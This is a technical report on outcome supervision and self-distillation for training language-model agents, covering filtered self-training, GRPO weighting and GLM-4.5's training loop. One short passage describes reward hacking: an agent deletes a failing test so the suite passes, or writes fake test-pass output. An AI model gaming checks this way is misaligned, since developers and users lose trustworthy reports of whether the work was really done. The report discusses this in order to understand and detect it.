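# Iterative self-distillation and outcome supervision for training language-model agents

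## Agents, final outcomes and training on one's own outputs

A language-model agent acts in an environment over several turns, for example by calling tools, browsing or editing code. Under outcome supervision, the developer grades only the final result of each attempt at a task. Under iterative self-distillation, the developer repeatedly trains the model on outputs or predictions of its own latest version. The two methods are easy to combine. The agent attempts many tasks, an automatic check finds the attempts that succeeded, and the developer trains the next version of the model on those. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used both methods to train the agents in their GLM-4.5 model, according to *GLM-5* (2026), their technical report on its successor.

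This approach is appealing because nobody has to write example solutions or judge the agent's intermediate steps. However, a successful attempt may contain many bad steps, and checking only the final outcome does not separate them from the good ones.

### The basic terms

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software library, where a function that averages a column of figures crashes when the column is empty. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code. It searches for the function, reads the file, reproduces the crash and tries an edit. The edit breaks something elsewhere, so the agent undoes it and tries another. After thirty turns the agent stops, and a single run of the test suite shows whether all the tests pass.

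A turn, or step, is one output of the model together with the environment's reply, such as a command and what it printed. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the files, the command line and the programs it can run. The thirty outputs and thirty replies, in order, make up the trajectory, or run. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next output a probability, depending on what has happened so far. For a chatbot, that history is mostly the conversation. For an agent, it also includes observations returned by tools, and a memory system may change which part of the history the model can see (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). The scaffold is the layer of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model, which Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*,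 treat as the other half of an agent. Developers can improve the scaffold too, but self-distillation and outcome supervision change the model's weights.

There are several ways to change those weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a text and adjusts the model so that each next token of the text (a word or a piece of one) becomes more probable. For example, the model could learn to reproduce a good thirty-turn repair session recorded by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces the session itself. The developer scores the result with a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to make outputs that led to high reward more probable. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. The student can imitate text that the teacher wrote (hard distillation) or match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (soft distillation). During a repair,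 for example, the teacher might give the word "if" a probability of 0.7 and "try" 0.2. A hard target contains only the word the teacher wrote, while a soft target also shows that "try" was a reasonable alternative.

Scoring the finished repair with the test suite, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is outcome supervision. Step-level supervision, often called process supervision, would grade each step separately, including the search, the first edit and its reversal.

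Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a run caused its result. If the tests fail, the agent may have misread the file at turn 4, or it may have made no mistakes until a typing error at turn 29. A single pass or fail gives at most one bit of information, however long the run. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call this a severe bottleneck for current reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*.

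The tests might also pass because the agent deleted the test for empty columns. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining the reward without doing the intended task. A grader that checks only the result gives this run the same score as a real repair, so training will make both more likely.

### Two meanings of self-distillation

Papers published within a few months of each other use "self-distillation" for two different procedures. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) uses it to mean training a model on its own generations. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) uses it to mean distillation in which the teacher and student are the same model with different inputs. The teacher usually has information that is available only during training.

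The usual version of the former is filtered self-training, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The agent attempts the repair eight times, say, and two attempts pass the tests. The developer throws away the other six and fine-tunes the model on the two. Written as a quantity to minimise, this is

$$L_{\text{filter}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid h_n)\Big]$$

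where τ is a run by the latest version of the model, R(τ) is 1 if the run passed and 0 if it failed, y_n is the n-th token that the model wrote, h_n is everything in its context before that token, and π_θ is the policy in training. R(τ) stands outside the sum. Every token of a passing run therefore gets the same encouragement, including the tokens of the edit that the agent later had to undo, and a failed run contributes nothing.

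Some researchers train models on their own outputs without filtering them. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that this had improved code generation in earlier work. Its own experiments on mathematics, science and coding, however, found that training on unchecked outputs can lower performance, and that strict checking by the model itself improves it. Filtering therefore probably matters, though how much may depend on the task.

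The other procedure is self-distillation with privileged information. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe the arrangement. One model plays two parts: as the student it gets the bare question, and as the "self-teacher" it gets some further context too, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. Training brings the student's predictions into line with the self-teacher's. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give a small example. The student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt has the same question followed by a worked solution ending in 14. The student writes an answer, and both versions of the model then assign probabilities to each next token along that answer. The teacher writes nothing itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

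$$L_{\text{priv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{n} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid h_n, c),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here c is the privileged information, π_T is the model acting as teacher, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The update changes only the student's side, because otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and lose the benefit of c.

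Hübotter and colleagues use error messages as privileged information, and one of their examples is a division by zero, reported with the line number and the input that caused it. Suppose that the agent fixing the bug began to edit the wrong file at turn 9, and that the model gave the first token of that edit a probability of 0.6. With the final error message in its context, the same model gives that token a probability of only 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.1/0.6), is about −1.8, and because it is negative, the update will make the token less likely. At turn 10 the agent listed a directory. The error message has no bearing on that step, so the two predictions nearly agree and the update changes almost nothing. The method has in effect graded individual steps of a failed run without anyone labelling them.

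A student can learn only from a teacher that is better in some respect, and the two procedures create this advantage differently. In filtered self-training, it comes from selection. If an agent passes the tests a quarter of the time, discarding its failed runs leaves a training set in which every run passes. With privileged information, the advantage comes from information that only the teacher is given. This idea is older than its present name. In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave without a long prompt as it had behaved with one, and called this context distillation.

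Filtered self-training and the method that Hübotter and colleagues propose are easily confused because both use one model twice, can start from the agent's own runs, and can go on for many rounds. The term "iterative self-distillation" therefore fits either. They can also use the same data. Where the environment returns only a pass or a fail, Hübotter and colleagues show the self-teacher a successful attempt at the same task as a hint while it assesses a failed one. Filtered self-training would use that successful attempt as the text to imitate. *GLM-4.5* (2025) uses "self-distillation" more loosely, for training one general model on the outputs of several specialised versions. This report's subject includes both main procedures, but a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other. For instance, filtered self-training wastes failed runs by construction, while the method of Hübotter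 and colleagues learns from them.

### From expert iteration to agents

The loop of acting, improving on the result and imitating the improvement is older than language-model agents. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it as expert iteration, for the board game Hex. A neural network, the "apprentice", chose moves quickly, and a slower search through possible continuations, the "expert", found better ones. The apprentice learned to imitate the expert's moves, and the expert then used the improved apprentice to guide its search. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the amount of unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

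*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models and replaced the search with a check of the final answer. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new version. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

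STaR's progress also eventually stops, a limit noticed early on, because questions that the model never answers correctly never enter the training set. To address this, STaR shows the model the correct answer, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and adds this reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had worked unaided. This step, called "rationalization", uses privileged information within filtered self-training, and both meanings of self-distillation can be traced to it. Zhao and colleagues changed the training target. STaR trains the model to imitate finished text, a hard target, while their method matches probabilities at every token of the student's attempt, whether or not the answer is correct.

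Some tasks have no exact check. A sentence, for example, has many acceptable translations. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, therefore scored outputs with a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences, and kept those above a threshold. They divided the loop into a "Grow" step, which samples a large batch of outputs, and several "Improve" steps, which train on that batch with a rising threshold. Using each batch more than once saves computation, because sampling takes the most. On a German-to-English benchmark, a second Grow step, with its Improve steps, added 5.3 points on the reward model's 100-point scale. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) later simplified the scheme to alternate between sampling and training, and applied it to mathematics and code.

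*ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, December 2023) applied a ReST-like loop to an agent that answered difficult questions by alternating between reasoning and looking things up. The loop trained on whole trajectories graded by AI feedback, and after two rounds a far smaller model performed about as well as the large one used at the start. This seems to be the first use of ReST-style rounds on an agent's full trajectories, though not the first time an agent learned from its own runs. *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022) had already used iterative "self-play" to teach a language model to use tools from a few demonstrations.

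### Why developers avoid step labels

Grading each step is the obvious remedy for the difficulty of assigning credit from one grade per run. The usual objection is the expense of labeling, which Zhao and colleagues describe as prohibitive and difficult to scale when training a step-grading model. The problem is worse for agents than for short answers. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University report more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments for GLM-5. Eight runs of thirty turns in each of 10,000 environments would produce 2.4 million turns to judge, compared with 80,000 executions of a test suite. The next round would produce new runs from a changed policy, and their turns would need judging too.

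The second difficulty, which money would not remove, is that even an expert often cannot tell how much a single step is worth. At turn 7 the agent adds a line that prints a variable, which repairs nothing but may reveal the cause of the crash. At turn 12 it makes a wrong edit, and the way the edit fails shows it where to look next. Reinforcement learning defines the value of a step precisely, as the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Anthony and colleagues write this as Q(s, a). Because this value depends on what the particular agent does next, printing the variable can be valuable for a strong agent and useless for a weak one. A human reading the transcript can only guess at the value. One can estimate it by restarting the agent from turn 7 many times and counting successes, but the repeated runs require extra computing time.

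A final result is much easier to check. A test suite runs in minutes without human attention, and a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one using almost no computation. But when the check is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, training can exploit the difference. Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm quickly learned to exploit two widely used automatic measures of translation quality, so that scores could rise while the translations got worse. A test suite is stricter than either measure, but it too checks only what its writers thought to test.

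Self-distillation with privileged information is partly an attempt to avoid choosing between labelling every step and checking only the final outcome. If a model that has been given the error message can identify the steps that went wrong, developers get something like step labels for little more effort than a final check takes. Whether the model identifies the right steps has to be tested experimentally.

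### What each kind of evidence can answer

Several kinds of evidence bear on these methods. Developers' reports on large models can show that a method is workable at full scale, but they rarely show how much it contributed, because a new model differs from the last one in its data, size and much else. Theory can establish under what assumptions a single final reward is enough to learn from, and how the amount of experience needed grows with the number of turns. Testing whether grading steps works better than grading results requires controlled comparisons that change only the grading and hold the model, the tasks and the computing budget fixed. Experiments with self-teachers test the same thing for step grades that the model supplies itself. Experiments that measure an agent after every round can show whether the gains continue, level off or turn into collapse, which is a fall in success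 or in the variety of the agent's behaviour. None of these methods shows what happened inside the runs that passed, so researchers have to read them. Audits of successful runs estimate how many really fixed the bug and how many only satisfied the tests. Researchers can also start with a model that has some unwanted habit, filter its outputs for success, train on the outputs that remain and check whether the resulting model has the habit.

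## How one round of training works, from sampling to update

In each round of training, the developer picks some tasks, has the agent attempt each one several times, and checks the final state of each attempt. The developer then updates the model using a weight for each attempt. A positive weight makes the model's outputs in that attempt more probable, a negative weight makes them less probable, and a weight of zero leaves the attempt out of training. Filtered self-training uses weights of 1 and 0. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with others at the same task, and its weights can be negative. The updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

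### Choosing tasks and grading runs

A task is suitable if a program can restore the same starting state for every attempt and check the final state without human help. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 2,438 such tasks for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, using problems that programmers had already fixed in 11 Python projects. Each task combines the code from before the fix, the other software it needs, and a test suite. On average, about ten of some 760 tests fail before the correct fix and pass after it. Preparing the tasks took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, but every later attempt requires only computation.

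The agent attempts each task several times because it may solve a hard task only occasionally, and the share of attempts that pass shows how hard the task is for the current model. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. A higher "temperature" setting evens out these probabilities, which gives more variety and more errors. *Beyond Human Data* sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem at a temperature of 0.7, while Pan and colleagues made 30 attempts per task at a temperature of 1.

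The check produces one number for the whole run, but the update needs a weight for every token. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats outcome supervision as a reward that is zero at every token except the last, where it is 1 if the final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning commonly weights a token by its return, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. If only the last token has a reward, and later rewards count in full, the return is the same at every token, so the result of the whole run determines the weight of every step.

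### Why training skips the environment's replies

A run contains text from two sources, the model and the environment, and its probability is a product of both:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here a_t is the model's output at turn t, o_t is the environment's reply, and h_t is everything in the context before that turn. The model's weights θ, which training changes, appear only in the factor π. The factor P describes the environment and does not depend on θ. For example, changing the weights does not change how a test suite reacts to a given edit. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient, which is the direction of change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. A policy gradient therefore involves only tokens that the model wrote.

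Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such safeguard. It treats the transcript as plain text and raises the probability of every token in it, including test output showing that all tests passed. The agent could learn to write such output itself instead of running the tests. File listings and error logs can also be much longer than the commands that produced them, in which case much of the training would go into predicting them.

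Developers avoid this with a loss mask, which multiplies the loss by 1 on the model's own tokens and by 0 on all other tokens. The masked replies stay in the context, so the agent still learns how to react to them. *GLM-4.5* describes this rule for its agent training, and *Beyond Human Data* computes the loss on the solutions but not on the questions.

### The filtered objective and the policy gradient

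Let F(θ) be the filtered self-training loss given earlier with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. It averages over runs from π_old, the version of the model that collected the data. What the developer wants to raise is the success rate:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Applying this to J gives

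$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_n\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid h_n)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient known as REINFORCE. If the data are fresh, meaning π_θ and π_old are still the same model, it also exactly equals the gradient of F. In that case, one small step of imitating successes is a step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1.

The two steps can differ in size. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that REINFORCE averages over all runs, while filtered fine-tuning averages over only the successes. If nine of 24 runs pass, the filtered step is about 2.7 times as long (24/9), which a smaller learning rate can offset. Averaging the successes within each task first divides each task's gradient by that task's pass rate, which gives the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate. Tasks that the agent rarely solves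 then count for more.

After the first step, the runs come from an outdated model. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the later steps as supervised steps towards the successful behaviour of the old policy, and no longer as policy-gradient steps for the current one. They can still improve the success rate, which follows from a simple inequality used in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025): any positive number u is at least 1 + ln u. Let u be the ratio between a run's new and old probability. Then

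$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big]\ \ge\ J(\theta_{\text{old}})+F(\theta)-F(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Any rise in F therefore guarantees at least an equal rise in the success rate on the training tasks. This assumes that F is computed over everything the old model might have done, but a real batch contains only a few runs per task, and a model can raise their likelihood by memorising them. The bound also loosens as the model changes. If a passing run becomes twice as probable, its contribution to the bound grows by a factor of 1.69, but if it becomes ten times as probable, its contribution grows by a factor of only 3.3.

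This suggests collecting new runs often, and some direct evidence supports this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on filtered solutions from the starting model, and another on filtered solutions from its own current version. The two copies did about equally well early in training, but later the copy with fresh data was clearly ahead on two mathematics benchmarks.

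### The expectation-maximisation reading

*Beyond Human Data* calls its method ReST-EM and derives it from expectation-maximisation, a classical way of fitting a model when some relevant quantity is unobserved. The model should assign a high probability to success, which many different runs could achieve. The E-step calculates how likely each run is, given that the task was solved. The M-step fits the model to that distribution.

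Suppose that a model can produce only four different runs at some task, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the runs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 pass. The success rate is 0.4. The E-step removes the failures and rescales the rest, which gives the passing runs probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Writing this distribution as q, and the task's success rate as J_x, the method relies on the bound

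$$\log J_x(\theta)\ \ge\ -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

where KL measures how far the model's distribution is from q. Before the M-step the two sides are equal, since the distance is ln 2.5 and the success rate is 1/2.5. The M-step reduces the distance, so the success rate must rise. If the model matched q perfectly, every run would pass. Real models fall short of this because the developer has only a sample from q, and because fitting one task changes the model's behaviour on others.

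Filtering does not change the relative probabilities of the runs that pass. The two passing runs in this calculation keep their ratio of three to one. If the more probable one is clumsy and the other clean, the clumsy one remains three times as probable, because the target is the model's own behaviour in the cases where it succeeded.

The E-step normalizes q to sum to 1 for each task, so every task with at least one passing solution would count equally. The training objective in *Beyond Human Data* omits this normalization, so each task counts in proportion to its number of passing solutions. To keep easy tasks from dominating the data, the researchers included at most ten solutions per task.

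### Continuing from the latest model or starting again

The latest model collects the next batch of data, but the developer can train either that model or an earlier one on that batch. STaR and ReST-EM train the original model again in every round, while ReST continues from the latest. Restarting throws away side effects that have built up over the rounds, such as overfitting to the training tasks, but also anything useful the model learned that the new data do not contain.

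*Beyond Human Data* compared the two choices with one model trained on programming problems. Both versions performed about equally on similar problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. This is consistent with the idea that restarting limits overfitting, but a result from one model and one kind of task is weak evidence for a general rule.

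GRPO continues from the latest model because its gradient is accurate only near the policy that produced the runs. The approaches can also be combined. *GLM-4.5* ran reinforcement learning for a while, replaced the original fine-tuning data with outputs of the improved model, fine-tuned again on these, and resumed reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

### Comparing runs within a group

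A pass on a task the agent nearly always solves is less informative than a pass on one it nearly always fails. Reinforcement learning accounts for this by subtracting a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict the baseline at every token. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the network is hard to train when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of runs at the same task.

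If k of G runs pass, the average is μ = k/G. The advantage of run i, which serves as its weight, comes in two versions:

$$\hat A_i=R_i-\mu\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The original method divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not. In either case every token of the run gets the same advantage, and the method maximises

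$$\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_n\min\Big(\rho_{i,n}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,n},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens that the model wrote in run i, and ρ is the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε at 0.2, for example, a token from a passing run earns nothing further once it has become 1.2 times as probable. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

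At the first step, ρ is 1, and the gradient is the same as the filtered one except that it is divided by length and uses the advantage in place of R. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) therefore describes GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards as weighted supervised learning on good and bad examples. Filtering corresponds to a baseline of zero, which *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes is true of supervised fine-tuning in general.

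Subtracting a baseline leaves the direction of the update unchanged on average. The probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, so the model cannot make every run more probable at once, and a constant added to every reward cancels out over many samples. The group average used as the baseline includes the run being assessed. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, compared with averaging only the other runs, this only multiplies the advantage by (G−1)/G, where G is the number of runs in the group. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8. On fresh data, filtering and undivided GRPO therefore estimate the same gradient, and the baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

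Bay and Yearick explain that, in large groups, dividing by σ changes the goal from raising the average pass rate to raising the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on each task. A small gain in pass rate then counts about 2.3 times as much on a task that the agent solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

### Three tasks with eight runs each

Suppose a batch contains three bugs to repair. The agent fixes a misspelled variable name in seven of eight runs and the bug with the empty column in two of eight. It fails in all eight runs on a timing fault that appears only when two processes run at once. The table shows the weight each run receives.

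| Task and result | Runs | Filtering | Filtering, at most two runs per task | Group mean | Group mean, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, pass | 7 | 1 | 1 for two runs, 0 for five | +0.125 | +0.38 |
| Spelling, fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| Column, pass | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Column, fail | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Timing, fail | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering keeps nine runs, seven of them from the easiest task. At the first step this imbalance matters less than it seems, because a pass on an easy task is close to what the model already does. In Bay and Yearick's simplest model, where a single number controls the agent's chance p of passing a task, each pass pushes that number up by 1 − p. If the pass rates in this batch are accurate, the seven spelling runs together push by 0.875 and the two column runs by 1.5. But filtered training usually takes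 many steps on the same data, and the model then learns the details of the runs, seven of which show how to fix a spelling mistake.

A cap of two runs per task, which Pan and colleagues also chose, leaves two spelling runs and two column runs. This cuts the easy task's share from 78% to 50% but discards five of the nine passing runs. The developer must also decide which spelling runs to keep. Choosing the shortest would favour runs without detours, so a cap can add a little information about the quality of the steps. The cap doesn't help with the timing fault, because the model still has no passing run to imitate for that task.

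With the group mean as baseline, the absolute weights add up to 1.75 in the spelling group and 3 in the column group. Dividing by σ raises these totals to 5.3 and 6.9, so the spelling task's share rises from 37% to 43%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as inflating the advantages of tasks that are almost decided. This is true of the single failed spelling run, which now has the largest weight in the batch. If a network fault caused that failure, the fault would have more influence than any of the agent's decisions. But according to Bay and Yearick's result, the size of a whole group's update is σ times the difference between the average gradients of its passing and failing runs. For a given difference, an evenly split group still produces the largest update, even after the division.

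Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, treats the extra emphasis on very easy and very hard tasks as a bias to remove. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing it reduces the influence of tasks with only a few passes, which may be the most instructive. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the effect over five training runs with groups of eight. When hard tasks contributed at all, the division scaled up their advantages about 17% more than those of easy tasks. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial tasks, GRPO brought the hardest quarter to a pass rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 without division. Larger steps may explain some of that gap. Since σ is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the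 learning rate is lowered.

The factor 1/|y_i| in the formula introduces a different distortion. It spreads a run's weight over its tokens, so each token in a failed run of 10,000 tokens receives a fifth of the penalty it would receive in a failed run of 2,000. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this encourages short correct answers and long wrong ones. When the paper's experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO, which also drops the length factor, curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The experiment removed both factors together, but the effect on length is what one would expect from removing the length factor. The distortion could matter more for agents, whose failed runs may last dozens of turns.

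### Groups without a signal

The timing task contributes nothing under any of the rules because all eight runs fail. Filtering leaves no runs to imitate, and every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. A task that the agent always solves also contributes nothing to GRPO, but filtering keeps all eight of its runs and needs a cap to limit training on tasks the agent has already mastered.

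If the agent passes a task with probability p, the chance that a group of G runs gives no signal is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

A group of eight runs gives no signal 10% of the time on a task with a pass rate of one in four, and 66% of the time when the pass rate is one in twenty. Groups in which every run fails are more common on long tasks. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Groups of eight would give no signal 44% of the time, and groups of 64 would still give none 17% of the time. On 11% of the problems, the model had always failed or always succeeded in 64 attempts, so larger groups would help little there.

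A common remedy is dynamic sampling, part of a method called DAPO. It discards groups without a signal and samples other tasks until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this gave the fastest learning but required 3.5 times as many samples. The extra sampling could cancel the gain for an agent whose runs take many minutes.

### Mistakes in passing runs and good work in failing ones

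In one of the two passing column runs, the agent edited the wrong function at turn 3. The tests showed the damage at turn 5, and the agent undid the edit at turn 6 and found the right repair at turn 14. The mistake gets the same weight as the rest of the run, which is 1 under filtering and 0.75 under GRPO, or 1.73 if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Both updates therefore make the mistake more probable. Suppose the agent had chosen the wrong function with probability 0.1. If one update moves the log-odds of that choice by half of the weighted gradient, the probability rises to 0.148 under filtering and to 0.135 under GRPO without the division. The agent also becomes more likely to undo a wrong edit, which is useful but unnecessary when it edits the right function first.

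Training on a large enough sample of passing runs would make the mistake rarer. Suppose the agent edits the wrong function in 40% of its runs at this task, and passes in 10% of those runs and 35% of the others. It then passes 25% of the time overall, but only 16% of the passing runs contain the mistake. A model that learned to imitate thousands of passing runs would make the mistake less than half as often as before. With only two passing runs, there is a 29% chance that at least one contains the mistake, in which case at least half of the training runs would contain it.

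GRPO also uses the failed runs. If a step occurs in n runs of a group, and m of those runs pass, its weights add up to m − nμ. A wrong edit that occurs in one passing and four failing column runs gets a total of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and becomes less probable. With only two failing runs, the total is +0.25. The comparison works best near the start of a run, before the attempts diverge. By turn 20, two runs may have no comparable steps.

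Failing runs raise the opposite problem, because they can contain good turns. In one of the six failed column runs, the agent reproduced the crash, found the right function and wrote a correct repair, all within 28 turns. At turn 29 it mistyped a name while tidying up, and the tests failed. Filtering discards the whole run, including the good turns. GRPO gives every turn a weight of −0.25, or −0.58 after division by the standard deviation, and so makes the 28 good turns less probable along with the mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, considers the reverse order, where a wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup that the survey cites, so a single mistake can affect many correct turns.

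Again, the other runs partly offset this. If all eight runs begin by reading the same file, that step gets a weight of +0.75 in two runs and −0.25 in the other six, which sum to zero. Training can still discourage a good step that occurs mostly in failing runs, such as an unusual but sound way of reproducing the crash.

Negative weights can also make training unstable. They push down the logarithm of a failed run's probability, which has no lower limit, so repeated training on the same failure can keep distorting the model. Clipping is one way to prevent this. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that an objective without failed runs has an upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero.

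The evidence on whether negative weights are worth these side effects is inconclusive. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did better than filtering with fresh data. However, GRPO used graded scores from a reward model, while filtering used a simple check of the answer, so the negative weights may not explain the difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied only the weighting rule, in a one-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. Neither removing the baseline, so that only correct answers received a weight, nor changing the divisor made much difference. Dr. GRPO did slightly better, but the gap was no larger than the difference between two repeats of the same experiment. These runs lasted only 80 steps and involved single answers, so they are weak evidence about long agent runs.

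### Common additions to the basic round

Most developers add rules about the form of a run. *GLM-4.5*, for instance, stops a run at the first malformed tool call and gives it a reward of zero. Other rules give a small bonus for good form. Xi and colleagues, for example, gave a wrong answer in mathematics a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 if it was a number.

GRPO can give such a bonus as much weight as solving the task. Suppose that all eight runs on the timing fault fail, but five of them earn 0.1 for correct tool calls. Subtracting only the group mean gives small weights of +0.04 and −0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards and turns these weights into +0.77 and −1.29, the same as if five runs had repaired the fault.

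Developers also remove broken runs. When sampling data from their specialised models, the GLM-4.5 team discarded repetitive, very short and cut-off samples, and checked that runs with tools had reached the expected final state. With filtering, removing broken runs adds another condition for keeping a run. With GRPO, it also changes the baseline. If two of the six failed column runs reached the turn limit and the developer drops them, the mean reward rises to one third, and the remaining weights become +0.67 and −0.33. The two long runs go unpenalised. Counting them as failures would teach the agent to finish sooner, but would also discourage slow and careful work.

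As the model improves, more groups contain only passing attempts, so the developer has to supply harder tasks to keep a training signal. GLM-4.5's reasoning training switched to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts but could solve within 512. Xi and colleagues instead varied the difficulty of a single task. They started the model near the end of a correct solution, where success was likely, then moved the starting point back towards the beginning. Each stage rewarded only the final answer, but focused learning on the few steps the model had not yet mastered.

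Moving strictly from late to early starting points was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because performance dropped at each change of stage. Mixing all the starting points worked better, gaining an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. To train this way, an agent would need a correct demonstration and an environment that can return to any point in it. For the timing fault, the agent might start at turn 25 of an engineer's repair, with the files as they were then. If a few of its eight runs passed, the group would provide a training signal.

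## What developers report from training large models

In August 2025, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University reported that they had trained GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, to act as an agent by alternating reinforcement learning with self-distillation. DeepSeek had published a related method in January 2025, and other developers have since described their own versions.

### The GLM-4.5 loop

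The team first fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples (a "cold start") until it could reason and call tools well enough to earn some reward, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward for a whole run depended on the accuracy of the final answer in web-search tasks and on tests in coding tasks, which came from real software projects. Malformed tool calls received zero reward, so individual steps were checked, but only for syntax. A well-formed search for the wrong thing did not lower the reward unless it made the final answer less accurate.

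In *GLM-4.5*, the team used reinforcement learning until training reached a plateau or a set number of steps, then fine-tuned a new starting model on the improved agent's responses. They resumed reinforcement learning from this new model on harder tasks. *GLM-4.5* explains that they did this because reinforcement learning on agent tasks takes a long time.

That explanation is incomplete. The trained model was already good, so the team could have kept training it on harder tasks without making a copy first. Perhaps the copy regains some of the variety in behaviour that reinforcement learning had removed, or reduces overfitting, as restarting seemed to do in *Beyond Human Data*. *GLM-4.5* tests neither possibility, and it doesn't report the number of cycles or the scores before and after each one.

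The team experimented with the distillation that merged its experts in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat into one model. After the responses had been filtered, dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved results in mathematics and science by 2–4%. Sampling four responses for each remaining prompt added another 1–2%.

### An objective with a missing factor
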